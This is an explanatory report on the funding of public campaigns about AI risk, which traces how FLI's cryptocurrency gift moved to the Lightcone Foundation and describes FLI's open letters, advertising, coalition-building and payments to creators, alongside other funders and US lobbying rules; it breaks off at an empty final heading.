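# Who funds public campaigns on AI risk: the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the donors behind pause groups

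## What are outside tactics, and why did they need other funders?

AI safety is a field of research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. For most of its history, the field relied on philanthropic donors, who paid for researchers and policy experts and for training new ones. Few people in the field addressed the general public. From about 2023, some turned to open letters, advertising, street protests and campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems.

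Much of the money for this public work came from three sources. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that became rich through a cryptocurrency gift in 2021, runs campaigns and makes grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, who made a fortune as an early Skype employee. Individual donors gave directly to campaign groups, some of which had little other income. The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), mostly avoided protest and mass campaigning. The question is therefore whether the other donors' money changed what the field does or only paid for some extra, peripheral activity.

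### Inside and outside tactics

Inside tactics are ways of gaining influence through research, expert advice, and jobs in AI companies or government. Outside tactics apply public pressure through open letters, advertising, protest, mass lobbying by citizens, and campaigns against companies.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, owes much to inside tactics. It hired technical experts from the leading AI companies, and other countries then set up similar institutes, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a 2025 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. The article also describes an outside tactic, a week-long hunger strike by the activist Michaël Trazzi outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Trazzi had decided that a company can easily ignore a one-day protest.

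A co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, has done both inside and outside work and compares them in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026). Insiders talk directly to the official in charge. They choose their words carefully, settle for small improvements and keep the conversation private so that the official will trust them. Outsiders can say publicly that they fear extinction, and they bet that the message will reach policymakers through the media they read. Insiders can lose access to a minister's adviser at the next election, and if they only propose what officials already find acceptable, they may never get to the measures that matter. Outsiders who hold out for a moratorium may pass over easier requests, such as mandatory incident reporting, that a government would grant.

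The essay calls these portraits caricatures at two ends of a spectrum, and CeSIA uses both kinds of tactics. About 70 percent of its work consists of things like private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. Yet the same co-founder initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal. In private meetings, CeSIA also cites its poll in which French respondents backed such red lines by nine to one, to assure political advisers that the idea carries no political risk. The British nonprofit ControlAI likewise briefs members of parliament and pays YouTube creators to talk about extinction. The labels therefore fit tactics better than organisations, which makes it harder to sort grants into two categories by recipient.

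The field kept to inside tactics partly because many of its members feared that publicity would start a race to build the very systems they worried about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) grants that the fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned of the danger but also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Inside work had also produced results, and Transformer lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order and the EU moved to delay parts of the Act, so by late 2025 the case for relying on experts working quietly looked weaker than it had two years before.

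Protests cost little, but reaching people who do not already care about AI risk costs much more, and funders help pay for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) that ControlAI's own videos drew just over 8,000 views on its YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. Views are a weak measure of changed minds, but they show how much a campaign's audience can depend on its budget.

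### Who pays for AI safety work

The most complete recent overview is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund last updated on November 1, 2026. These are the eight largest funders in its table, by expected funding for 2026.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropy financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409M | $1B |
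| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund run from the UK and Sweden | no figure | $100M |
| SFF | Grant rounds for Tallinn and, from 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M |
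| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given to all causes since 2011, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient gave nearly twelve times as much to AI safety as SFF did in 2025. The bulletin's figures for that year, including those for smaller funders, add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient gave 72 percent. In the 2026 figures, its share falls to a little over half, even though its giving more than doubles, because so many other donors have arrived.

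Manifund calls many of these numbers best guesses and warns that some money appears in two rows, as when Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. The boundaries of the field also vary between counts. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026, for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). Manifund reached its higher figure for 2025 by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds. By either count, one donor couple supplied most of the traceable money for 2025.

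FLI is not in the table. Manifund lists it under a separate heading, "Not included", with eight grants totaling $7.08 million for 2025. That is about a fifth of SFF's total, but it understates FLI's spending because it covers only grants to others, and FLI also spends money on campaigns under its own name. The other totals don't measure support for outside tactics either. SFF's $35 million, for instance, went to 88 grants of many kinds.

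### How campaign groups came to be short of money

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions that AI might pose an existential risk. This spending produced trained people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The newspaper describes the recent effort to reach the public through social media as a change of strategy. It names Moskovitz and Tallinn as the most influential donors, but no one else was spending on Coefficient's scale. Groups whose tactics Coefficient did not favour had to rely on other donors, and could not easily make up the difference.

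Coefficient Giving's recent grants fit this account. Those it singled out in September 2026 included $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), more than $70 million for the technical laboratory Redwood Research, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of the technology. None of its examples is a campaign group, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because Coefficient was describing its technical, security and fieldbuilding work, which would not be expected to include protest groups. Its staff have also shown interest in at least one form of public pressure. Their May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lists a credible scorecard of AI companies among the projects they would like someone to start.

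In the comments on that post, a Coefficient grantmaker explained why organisations that Coefficient rates highly can still lack money. One reason was that some want a wider range of funders, and money from other sources is scarcer than Coefficient's. An organisation with no prospect of a Coefficient grant can apply only to those other sources.

The Midas Project, a small US watchdog that campaigns against AI companies whose conduct it considers unsafe, began in 2024 with around $25,000 and volunteer help. It used them to press an AI coding start-up to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to co-lead a petition against OpenAI. Late that year its founder, Tyler Johnston, was trying to raise another $119,000. Johnston wrote in *The Midas Project*, on Manifund, that the group had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, and that its largest institutional grant so far was $31,000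 from SFF. Most of the rest came from individuals. Johnston told prospective donors that, according to feedback the group had received, some institutional funders found such adversarial work hard to support, mainly because of the reputational and legal risks.

This is one founder's account, given during a fundraising drive, and Johnston did not name the funders. A funder could also have turned The Midas Project down because it was months old, had only one full-time employee or, as Johnston admitted, had no strong record yet of changing how the large companies behave. Still, the explanation is plausible. A foundation that wants AI companies to share information with its grantees, or to hire them, risks losing that cooperation if it funds a campaign against those companies. The sums were also tiny. Johnston thought that $30,000 would be enough to hire a second person. The group further narrowed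 its options by refusing direct contributions from the companies it monitors and from their leaders, according to its donation page, *The Midas Project*.

The CeSIA co-founder suspects that private work with officials is the neglected kind, and warns funders in *The invisible side of AI governance* that they may overlook it because it leaves so little to show. Public campaigns and private work could both be neglected, since Coefficient's largest grants went to research, which is neither.

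### The legal forms of advocacy money

A US donor who wants to fill the gap also has to choose which type of legal entity to fund, and the choice limits how the money can be used. Most nonprofits in this field are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, these charities may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only to a limited extent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) explains.

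Lobbying here means attempts to influence legislation. By default, the IRS, the US tax agency, considers all the circumstances to judge whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, and it counts volunteers' time as well as money. Most charities other than churches and private foundations can choose a numerical test instead, which the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out. A charity that spends up to $500,000 a year on its mission may use 20 percent of that for lobbying. The rate on each further slice of spending falls to 15, then 10, then 5 percent, and the limit never exceeds $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. A group that spends $50 million may therefore use only 2 percent of it for lobbying. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much over a four-year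 period.

Under this definition, many outside tactics are not lobbying. A charity can pay for a protest outside a company's offices, or for an advertisement about extinction, without using any of its lobbying allowance, as long as neither takes a side on a law. A campaign that asks citizens to press Congress for a bill to pause AI development does count against the allowance.

Private foundations, where large family fortunes are usually held, are charities that must follow stricter rules than other charities. A foundation owes a special tax on any money it spends on lobbying, according to the federal regulation that FindLaw reproduces. Donors also use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction at once, and later advises the sponsor where to send the money. Because the sponsor is legally the giver, a published grant list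 may show the sponsor's name instead of the donor's.

A campaign that wants to lobby without restriction needs a different kind of body, a "social welfare organization" under section 501(c)(4). The IRS confirms that lobbying can be such a body's main activity, and that it may do some election work as long as that is not its main activity. Donors generally cannot deduct their gifts, and many sponsors of donor-advised funds will not make grants to these bodies. This favours individuals who give from their own accounts and do not mind losing the deduction. Some organisations keep both a charity and a 501(c)(4), so that each can take money the other cannot use.

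Groups that want to spend money on elections can use a super PAC, a political committee that may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign money, sets out this rule in *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. A super PAC may spend without limit for or against candidates if it does not coordinate with them, but it may not give them money. It must also report its donors to the FEC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. Anyone can therefore look up who paid, unless the listed donor is another organisation that keeps its own supporters private.

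## How did the Future of Life Institute become rich, and where is the money now?

A single gift lets FLI pay for public campaigns on a far larger scale than groups like The Midas Project can. For its first seven years it was a small charity, taking in between $2.1 million and $3.3 million a year from 2015 to 2019 and less than $500,000 in 2020, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Its best-known early donors were Elon Musk, who paid for its first programme of research grants, and Open Philanthropy, which gave $1.9 million according to the EA Forum. FLI's net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) rose from $2.4 million at the end of 2020 to $537.1 million a year later.

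### The Shiba Inu gift

The donor was Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded Ethereum, a widely used cryptocurrency platform. In August 2020 someone using the name Ryoshi created Shiba Inu, a "meme coin" (a cryptocurrency that starts as an internet joke and has few uses apart from trading). Ryoshi sent Buterin half of all the coins without being asked. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) reported that Ryoshi argued the coin would survive and grow as long as Buterin did not sell.

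By May 2021 a boom in meme coins had made Buterin's holdings very valuable on paper. He gave half of what he had left to an Indian Covid relief fund and half to FLI. The Indian fund received more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins, along with other meme coins, worth an estimated $1.2 billion. The gift then pushed prices down. Shiba Inu fell by 33 percent, and two other coins in the gift, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, fell by 44 and 57 percent.

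Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the fund would probably get far less than the estimate. There were too few buyers for 50 trillion coins, so the fund would have to sell slowly to avoid a panic.

FLI had the same problem with its half. Buterin expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million from it, but by his account FLI got about $500 million. He attached no conditions to the gift. He has no role in FLI's decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, and he later criticised the direction it took.

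### Why the gift has more than one price

Most accounts, including InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, put Buterin's gift at $665.8 million. That figure matches FLI's tax return for 2021, whose data Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute* reproduces. The return lists $665,882,523 in non-cash gifts, presumably almost all of it Buterin's coins. Charities record donated property at its market value at the time of the gift.

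On the same return, FLI reported a net loss of $123,558,439 on the sale of assets, which means it sold them for less than their recorded value. If the whole loss was on Buterin's coins, the gift was worth $542.3 million after sales. This may be a little high, because FLI seems not to have sold everything by the end of the year. At that point it held $335.0 million in investments, about $78 million in cash and savings, and $123.9 million in unspecified "other assets", which may have included unsold coins. In 2022 it lost another $90.0 million on sales. Depending on how much of that loss came from the coins, FLI got between about $450 million and $540 million for them, and Buterin's figure is well within that range.

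The $500 million figure is the better measure of what FLI could afford, because nobody could have spent the other $166 million. Even $500 million is a huge sum for this field, not far below Manifund's total for all AI safety funding in 2025.

### How $537 million became $12 million

FLI held this fortune in its own name for little more than a year. Its *Statements of Financial Position* and the accompanying statement of income and spending contain all the numbers needed to trace how its assets fell.

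| FLI's accounts for 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | $537,063,467 |
| Plus donations, dividends and interest | $4,379,412 |
| Minus losses on investments | $150,826,323 |
| Minus grants to other organisations | $372,709,520 |
| Minus FLI's own programmes and administration | $6,329,533 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $11,577,503 |

FLI spent $379.0 million in total, 98 percent of it on grants. Donations brought in only $21,898, and the rest of its income was dividends and interest.

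The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) would have given readers a very different picture, because it left out the transfers that had moved most of the fortune elsewhere. It gave expenditure "for FLI activities" as $4.4 million and listed five grants, the largest of them $1.1 million for a biodiversity project. The report was not false, since it described these grants as a selection.

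In their tax returns, US charities name the American organisations they fund, and several commercial databases copy the lists. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* page lists grants of $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25,025,000 to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation. FLI describes both as related organisations. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, which cannot be right, because the recipients reported the money for 2022. According to Siviq, a website that republishes tax returns, the Lightcone Foundation's first return, for that year, shows $162,587,667 from a related organisation. Cause IQ, another database, lists $25,025,000 in contributions to the Future of Life Foundation for the same year.

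The smaller grants take more work, since Kindora mixes several years together. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* page counts five grants for 2022, and its figures for the following years make it possible to sort the rest of Kindora's list by elimination. Besides the two large transfers, the 2022 grants were:

- $2.95 million to the Improve the News Foundation, another related organisation
- $1.1 million to the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance, to launch the biodiversity project Wise Ancestors
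- $161,865 to Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, for a fellowship programme in machine learning.

In 2021, FLI gave $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of donor-advised funds. The Lightcone Foundation gave the same sponsor another $10 million in 2022 and stated in its tax return that the grant was to set up a donor-advised fund. Kindora wrongly dates the two grants to 2024 and 2025.

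The five grants from 2022 add up to $191.8 million. That leaves $180.9 million, almost half of what FLI gave away that year, without a named recipient in these databases. The most likely explanation is a grant abroad. The data from FLI's 2024 return, which Siviq also republishes, lists foreign grants by region without naming the recipients, so a large transfer to a foreign body could be missing from the databases' lists. Future of Life Institute Europe, a Geneva organisation, is an obvious candidate because the Lightcone Foundation's 2022 return lists it as a related organisation and gives its activity as grantmaking. This is an inference from a gap in the records, not a documented payment.

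### How the Lightcone Foundation supports FLI

The Lightcone Foundation, the charity that holds FLI's money, is easily confused with two other organisations. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the online forum LessWrong, and Lightcone Commons organises the grant rounds that began in 2026. The foundation's 2022 return does not list Lightcone Infrastructure as a related organisation.

That return lists no employees and four directors. Max Tegmark was president, Anthony Aguirre was secretary, Meia Chita-Tegmark was treasurer, and the fourth director was Tallinn, the main donor behind SFF. All four also sat on FLI's board, whose only other member was Victoria Krakovna. The foundation is legally separate from FLI, but the boards that could decide to send money between them were nearly identical.

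All of the foundation's contributions in 2022 came from related organisations, and the total exactly matches FLI's grant. Its capital therefore came from Buterin's gift, although most of it was in ordinary investments by the end of the year. The foundation then had $147.7 million, with $129.5 million in publicly traded securities and the rest mainly in hedge funds and private companies. FLI itself had $28,400 left in digital assets.

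The next year, money began to flow back.

| Year | Received from the Lightcone Foundation | FLI's net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0 | $11.6M |
| 2023 | $4.25M | $1.2M |
| 2024 | $21.05M | $5.1M |
| 2025 | $45.2M | $4.3M |

Two sources agree on the amounts of the 2023 and 2024 payments. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* record gifts of investments worth $4.25 million in 2023 and $21.05 million in 2024. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* page lists two grants to FLI in exactly these amounts, though it dates them to 2026. By the same process of elimination, FLI also gave the foundation another $6.5 million in 2023.

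For 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* report $45,197,838 from the Lightcone Foundation and $36,821 from all other donors combined. They also disclose that one donor supplied 99 percent of FLI's revenue. Germany's register of lobbyists, which lists FLI because it seeks contact with members of the Bundestag, confirms the donor's identity. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) names the Lightcone Foundation as the only large donor and describes its gift as unrestricted.

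FLI describes this arrangement publicly in general terms. In an earlier version of its finances page, *Finances* for 2024, it reported $85,000 in income from individual and new donors and said the rest of the year's spending came "out of our endowment". The current page refers to "funds functioning as an endowment". Both phrases fairly describe the money's purpose, but an endowment normally appears on the balance sheet of the institution it funds, and this one belongs to another charity.

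FLI's own balance sheet therefore understates the money available to it. At the end of 2025 it had total assets of $5.7 million, enough for about six weeks at that year's rate of spending. It keeps little in its own accounts and gets more from the Lightcone Foundation as needed. It also doesn't need to raise money from the public, unlike the small campaign groups that have to persuade new donors every year.

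The structure also has a legal advantage. Charities that depend on one source of money often count as private foundations, which face stricter rules on lobbying. FLI and the Lightcone Foundation avoid this because each is a "supporting organisation", a legal category for charities that exist to support another charity, in this case the Future of Life Foundation. FLI can therefore rely almost entirely on one donor's money and still lobby within the limits for ordinary charities. It is unclear whether its directors chose the structure for this reason.

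### How much is left

Kindora's page on the Lightcone Foundation lists $174.4 million without a label. Judging by the order of the numbers on Kindora's other pages, this is the foundation's total assets, probably at the end of 2024. If so, the foundation's investments did well, because it had more money than at the start even after giving away about $46 million since 2022.

Subtracting the 2025 grant to FLI leaves about $129 million. At that year's rate, the foundation could support FLI for a little under three more years. This estimate is rough because it leaves out investment gains or losses in 2025 and any grants to others. FLI received $25.3 million of the $46 million, and most of the rest went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($10.75 million) and the Improve the News Foundation ($8.0 million). Another $1.9 million went to the Beneficial AI Foundation, which is also a related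 organisation.

The capital of the wider group is harder to estimate. In FLI's 2025 accounts, the related organisations are those where Aguirre, its executive director, is also on the board:

- the Lightcone Foundation
- the Future of Life Foundation
- Future of Life Europe
- Future of Life Asia
- Future of Life Action and Research
- Wise Ancestors
- the Windfall Trust.

The Lightcone Foundation's 2022 return lists a somewhat different set of organizations, including the Improve the News Foundation, the Beneficial AI Foundation, the Civil Liberties Foundation and the Social AI Research Institute. Not all of the group's organizations work on AI. Wise Ancestors, for example, conserves biodiversity, so not everything the group owns is money for AI campaigns.

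They also share costs. At the end of 2025 the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308 for staff and other expenses FLI had paid on its behalf. In 2024 FLI paid its president, Tegmark, nothing, while a related organisation paid him $457,840. FLI's audited statements cover only FLI, so they don't show what the whole operation owns and costs. That would require combined accounts with the transfers between its members removed.

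Much of the original fortune is hard to trace for the same reason. The $180.9 million without a named recipient is more than the Lightcone Foundation's apparent assets at the end of 2024. If it went to the Geneva body, the largest share of Buterin's gift may be in Switzerland, outside the US tax returns that show most of the rest. Money in donor-advised funds is also hard to trace. The figure of about $129 million is therefore an estimate for one foundation, and FLI's directors could have more than twice as much available across all these organisations.

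## What has the Future of Life Institute spent on public campaigning?

FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined, with the Lightcone Foundation covering its costs. More than half went to other organisations as grants. FLI's accounts have no separate line for campaigns. The closest line is marketing and communications, where spending grew sixfold in two years to $5.8 million. In February 2026 FLI announced an advertising campaign that could cost more than that on its own.

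### How the budget grew

Germany's lobbying register holds the Future of Life Institute's audited accounts for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The figures below come from those accounts and are rounded to the nearest $100,000.

| FLI's spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | $9.2M | $7.3M | $26.7M |
| Marketing and communications | $1.0M | $1.9M | $5.8M |
| Payroll | $2.6M | $3.6M | $5.0M |
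| Legal and professional services | $1.9M | $2.0M | $4.4M |
| Contracts and awards | $0.7M | $1.2M | $2.0M |
| Travel and events | $0.5M | $0.9M | $1.7M |
| Everything else | $0.5M | $0.6M | $0.6M |
| Total | $16.3M | $17.4M | $46.2M |

Grants account for two thirds of the increase in FLI's spending in 2025. Its other spending nearly doubled, from $10.1 million to $19.5 million, and marketing grew faster than any other large item.

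The marketing figure understates FLI's spending on public campaigning because it leaves out the staff who write open letters and organise events. The $17.6 million that FLI spent on all its own programmes overstates it, because that total includes policy experts who advise officials rather than campaign publicly. The true figure for 2025 is somewhere between the two, plus whatever FLI's grantees spent on campaigns. FLI has funded PauseAI and PauseAI US, for example.

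It is unclear who received most of the $26.7 million in grants. Manifund's list of FLI's 2025 grants adds up to only $7.1 million. Much of the other $19.6 million may have gone to related organisations, which received at least half of what FLI gave away in 2022. However, US accounting rules require organisations to disclose important transactions with related parties, and FLI's 2025 accounts disclose money received from the Lightcone Foundation but no grants in the other direction. FLI's 2025 tax return should identify the American recipients.

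### Research grants and a cheap letter

The first large project that FLI announced after Buterin's gift was a $25 million programme of research grants on existential risks. It started in 2021 and included fellowships for young researchers in technical AI safety. FLI spent $16.1 million in total that year, according to ProPublica, so the $25 million was to be spent over several years. The fellowships carry Buterin's name and were still running in 2024.

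FLI had also made two short films about weapons that choose their own targets. Together they have had more than 75 million views, according to FLI's *Communications* page.

In March 2023 FLI published the open letter that made it widely known. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no leading company paused.

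The letter cost the Future of Life Institute (FLI) very little. FLI spent less than $1 million on marketing and communications in the whole of 2023, including for everything else it published. According to an earlier version of its accounts, spending on its own programmes rose only from $5.1 million in 2022 to $5.4 million in 2023. An organisation with far less money could have afforded the same letter, though it might not have had the staff and contacts that helped the letter spread.

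In 2024, FLI and The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, published a letter about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Nearly 4,000 people signed it, according to FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026).

That year it also started working with groups that had no particular interest in existential risk. Its Campaign to Ban Deepfakes demanded legal liability for everyone involved in making and distributing deepfakes, including the companies that supply the technology. FLI's partners included ControlAI, the advocacy group Encode and the National Organization for Women. FLI credits this coalition with helping the campaign for SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have set safety rules for the largest AI models.

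The new research grants in the same report were small by comparison. FLI gave ten applicants $15,000 each for papers on how AI might affect poverty, health, energy and climate change, and selected six proposals for international institutions to govern advanced AI. More recently, it has also offered grants for outreach to educate "stakeholder groups" and the general public about AI.

### The statement against superintelligence

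In October 2025 FLI published a second major letter, with a more ambitious demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it.

More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety, a US research and advocacy nonprofit, covered it in its *AI Safety Newsletter*. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. The Center considered them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

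Unlike the pause letter, whose signatories asked for one specific measure with a time limit, the 2025 statement had no time limit and no plan for enforcing a prohibition. The policy analyst Dean Ball criticised these omissions and argued that a moratorium would be hard to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Both arguments have some merit. A vague demand is easier for very different people to sign, which helps explain why the signatories are so varied, but they may disagree about what a government should do.

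Alongside the statement, FLI released a poll in which about two in three American adults agreed that nobody should create superintelligence at least until it is proven safe and controllable. A signature count shows only how many supporters a campaign has reached, so FLI has used polls to argue that the wider public shares those supporters' view.

### Advertising to people outside the field

On February 9, 2026, FLI launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for AI regulation. In *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, Hardin (2026) announced on FLI's behalf that the campaign could cost up to $8 million. FLI planned to start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, spending a six- or seven-figure sum in each state. The $8 million is a ceiling rather than recorded spending, but it is nearly three times FLI's marketing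 costs for 2023 and 2024 combined. The campaign started in 2026, so its cost is on top of the $5.8 million in the accounts for 2025.

The script Hardin quotes is about work and family and does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It praises the hands that built America and says a machine cannot take pride in a day's work or teach a son right from wrong.

One likely reason for this is that ads about jobs and children address fears viewers already have. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships.

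Tax law also limits what the campaign can say. If FLI uses the IRS's numerical test, it can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, so most of an $8 million campaign has to avoid taking a side on particular bills, even in states whose legislatures are debating AI laws.

At the launch, FLI justified the campaign by arguing that most Americans outside Washington and Silicon Valley, including Trump voters, already want regulation, but that the debate before the 2026 elections left out their views. It also cited technology companies' heavy spending, through super PACs, to elect candidates who oppose regulation. The ads were supposed to show politicians that their own voters disagreed with them. All five states elected a senator that November, which may have influenced the choice of states, although Hardin mentioned only that several of them were considering AI laws. As a charity, FLI could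 not use the ads to support or oppose a candidate.

Disappointment with earlier efforts led to this spending. In the 2024 report, Tegmark and Aguirre wrote that the rapid progress of AI had proved them right that companies' voluntary commitments were inadequate. They described the veto of SB 1047 as a setback that came despite support from both parties, experts and the public. FLI concluded that broad agreement isn't enough if politicians can ignore it without consequences.

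### A coalition with unions, churches and conservatives

FLI was building a coalition at the same time. In January 2026 it invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else would be there. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives and progressive organisers, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a report from The Verge reproduced by the Institute for Family Studies. The agenda in the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) dates the meeting to January 26–28. Aguirre opened it by telling the participants that 95 percent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted regulation of AI, according to a participating organisation's account in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*.

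The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 4, 2026, a list of 33 principles. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, gives examples:

- no legal personhood for AI
- labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot
- criminal liability for executives responsible for certain extreme harms.

The supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Individual supporters included Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, and Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate. ControlAI, PauseAI and CeSIA also signed.

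The full list of endorsers, published with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), is more impressive for its range than its length. It has hundreds of organisations, but these include a photography business and a travel agency, and several names appear twice. FLI itself is on the list, as is one of its related organisations, the Windfall Trust. Some supporters had reservations. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, added a note saying that some of the provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

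To reach people outside these organisations, the drafters turned to Ekō, which runs online petitions. According to Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), they asked it to help make this the largest public campaign on AI in history and promised to deliver the petition to policymakers and company executives around the world.

The coalition next met in public on September 15, 2026, when FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington to press Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026). FLI counted more than 650 participants, which is compatible with the New York Times estimate of several hundred cited in Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026).

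Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon also wanted tougher restrictions, but wanted to cut China off from American chips and other AI technology first. In *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Curi (2026) concluded that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what these should be. This difference matters a lot for a pause, because Sanders's plan depends on cooperation with China, while Bannon wants to cut it off from AI technology.

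The day after the assembly, Senator Elizabeth Warren came out in favour of a pause on advanced AI. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill for a pause and a ban on superintelligence earlier that month, and Sanders had held a Senate briefing on AI dangers the week before. The assembly gave these politicians a larger audience and some unusual allies, but there is no sign that FLI persuaded them to take their positions.

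The meeting in New Orleans, the declaration and the assembly all took place in 2026, so most of their costs should appear in FLI's next accounts. They were probably more expensive than an open letter, which needs no venue or travel. To build the coalition, FLI also had to find principles that a teachers' union and an evangelical leader could both accept, and many of the 33 principles concern children, relationships and jobs. The principles FLI tested in its poll still included its own priority, the prohibition on superintelligence.

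### Paying online creators

FLI also pays other people to talk about AI through its digital media accelerator, which began in 2025. The program supports creators who already have an audience or a good idea for reaching a new one. FLI's *Digital Media Accelerator* page suggests formats such as YouTube explainers, a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter about safety research or a podcast for general listeners. FLI especially wants creators who will cover AI safety regularly.

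Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026. According to the application form, FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month. A full year at that rate would have cost $1.2 million, or about $40,000 per project. The real average could be quite different because these figures are based on planned spending, not actual payments.

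The accounts do not list the accelerator separately, but it would fit under "contracts and awards", which came to $2.0 million in 2025. The grants figure was $658,000 higher in the earlier version of FLI's 2023 accounts, and the later version lists that amount under "contracts and awards". The line therefore seems to cover payments that resemble grants but go to individuals or companies. It would also have to include prizes, such as the more than $100,000 FLI offered for creative works based on an essay by Aguirre.

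The one condition FLI sets for successful applicants on the programme's page is that they disclose its support in a way that suits their platform. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, was stricter and required 60 percent of what participants published to be about AI's impact on society.

FLI can still influence the content by choosing whom to fund. Since September 2026 it has prioritized three topics: harms and incidents caused by advanced AI, the possibility of losing control of it, and the industry's "race-to-replace", which is FLI's own campaign slogan. Creators who want the money have a reason to adopt FLI's view before they apply, even if nobody at FLI edits their videos.

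Paid creators have an advantage over FLI's own channels because their audiences already trust them. It is unclear whether the accelerator has reached many people, because FLI has given the number of projects but not the size of their audiences. The large audiences that The Philadelphia Inquirer reported for sponsored videos came from ControlAI's collaborations.

### Evidence on opinion and votes

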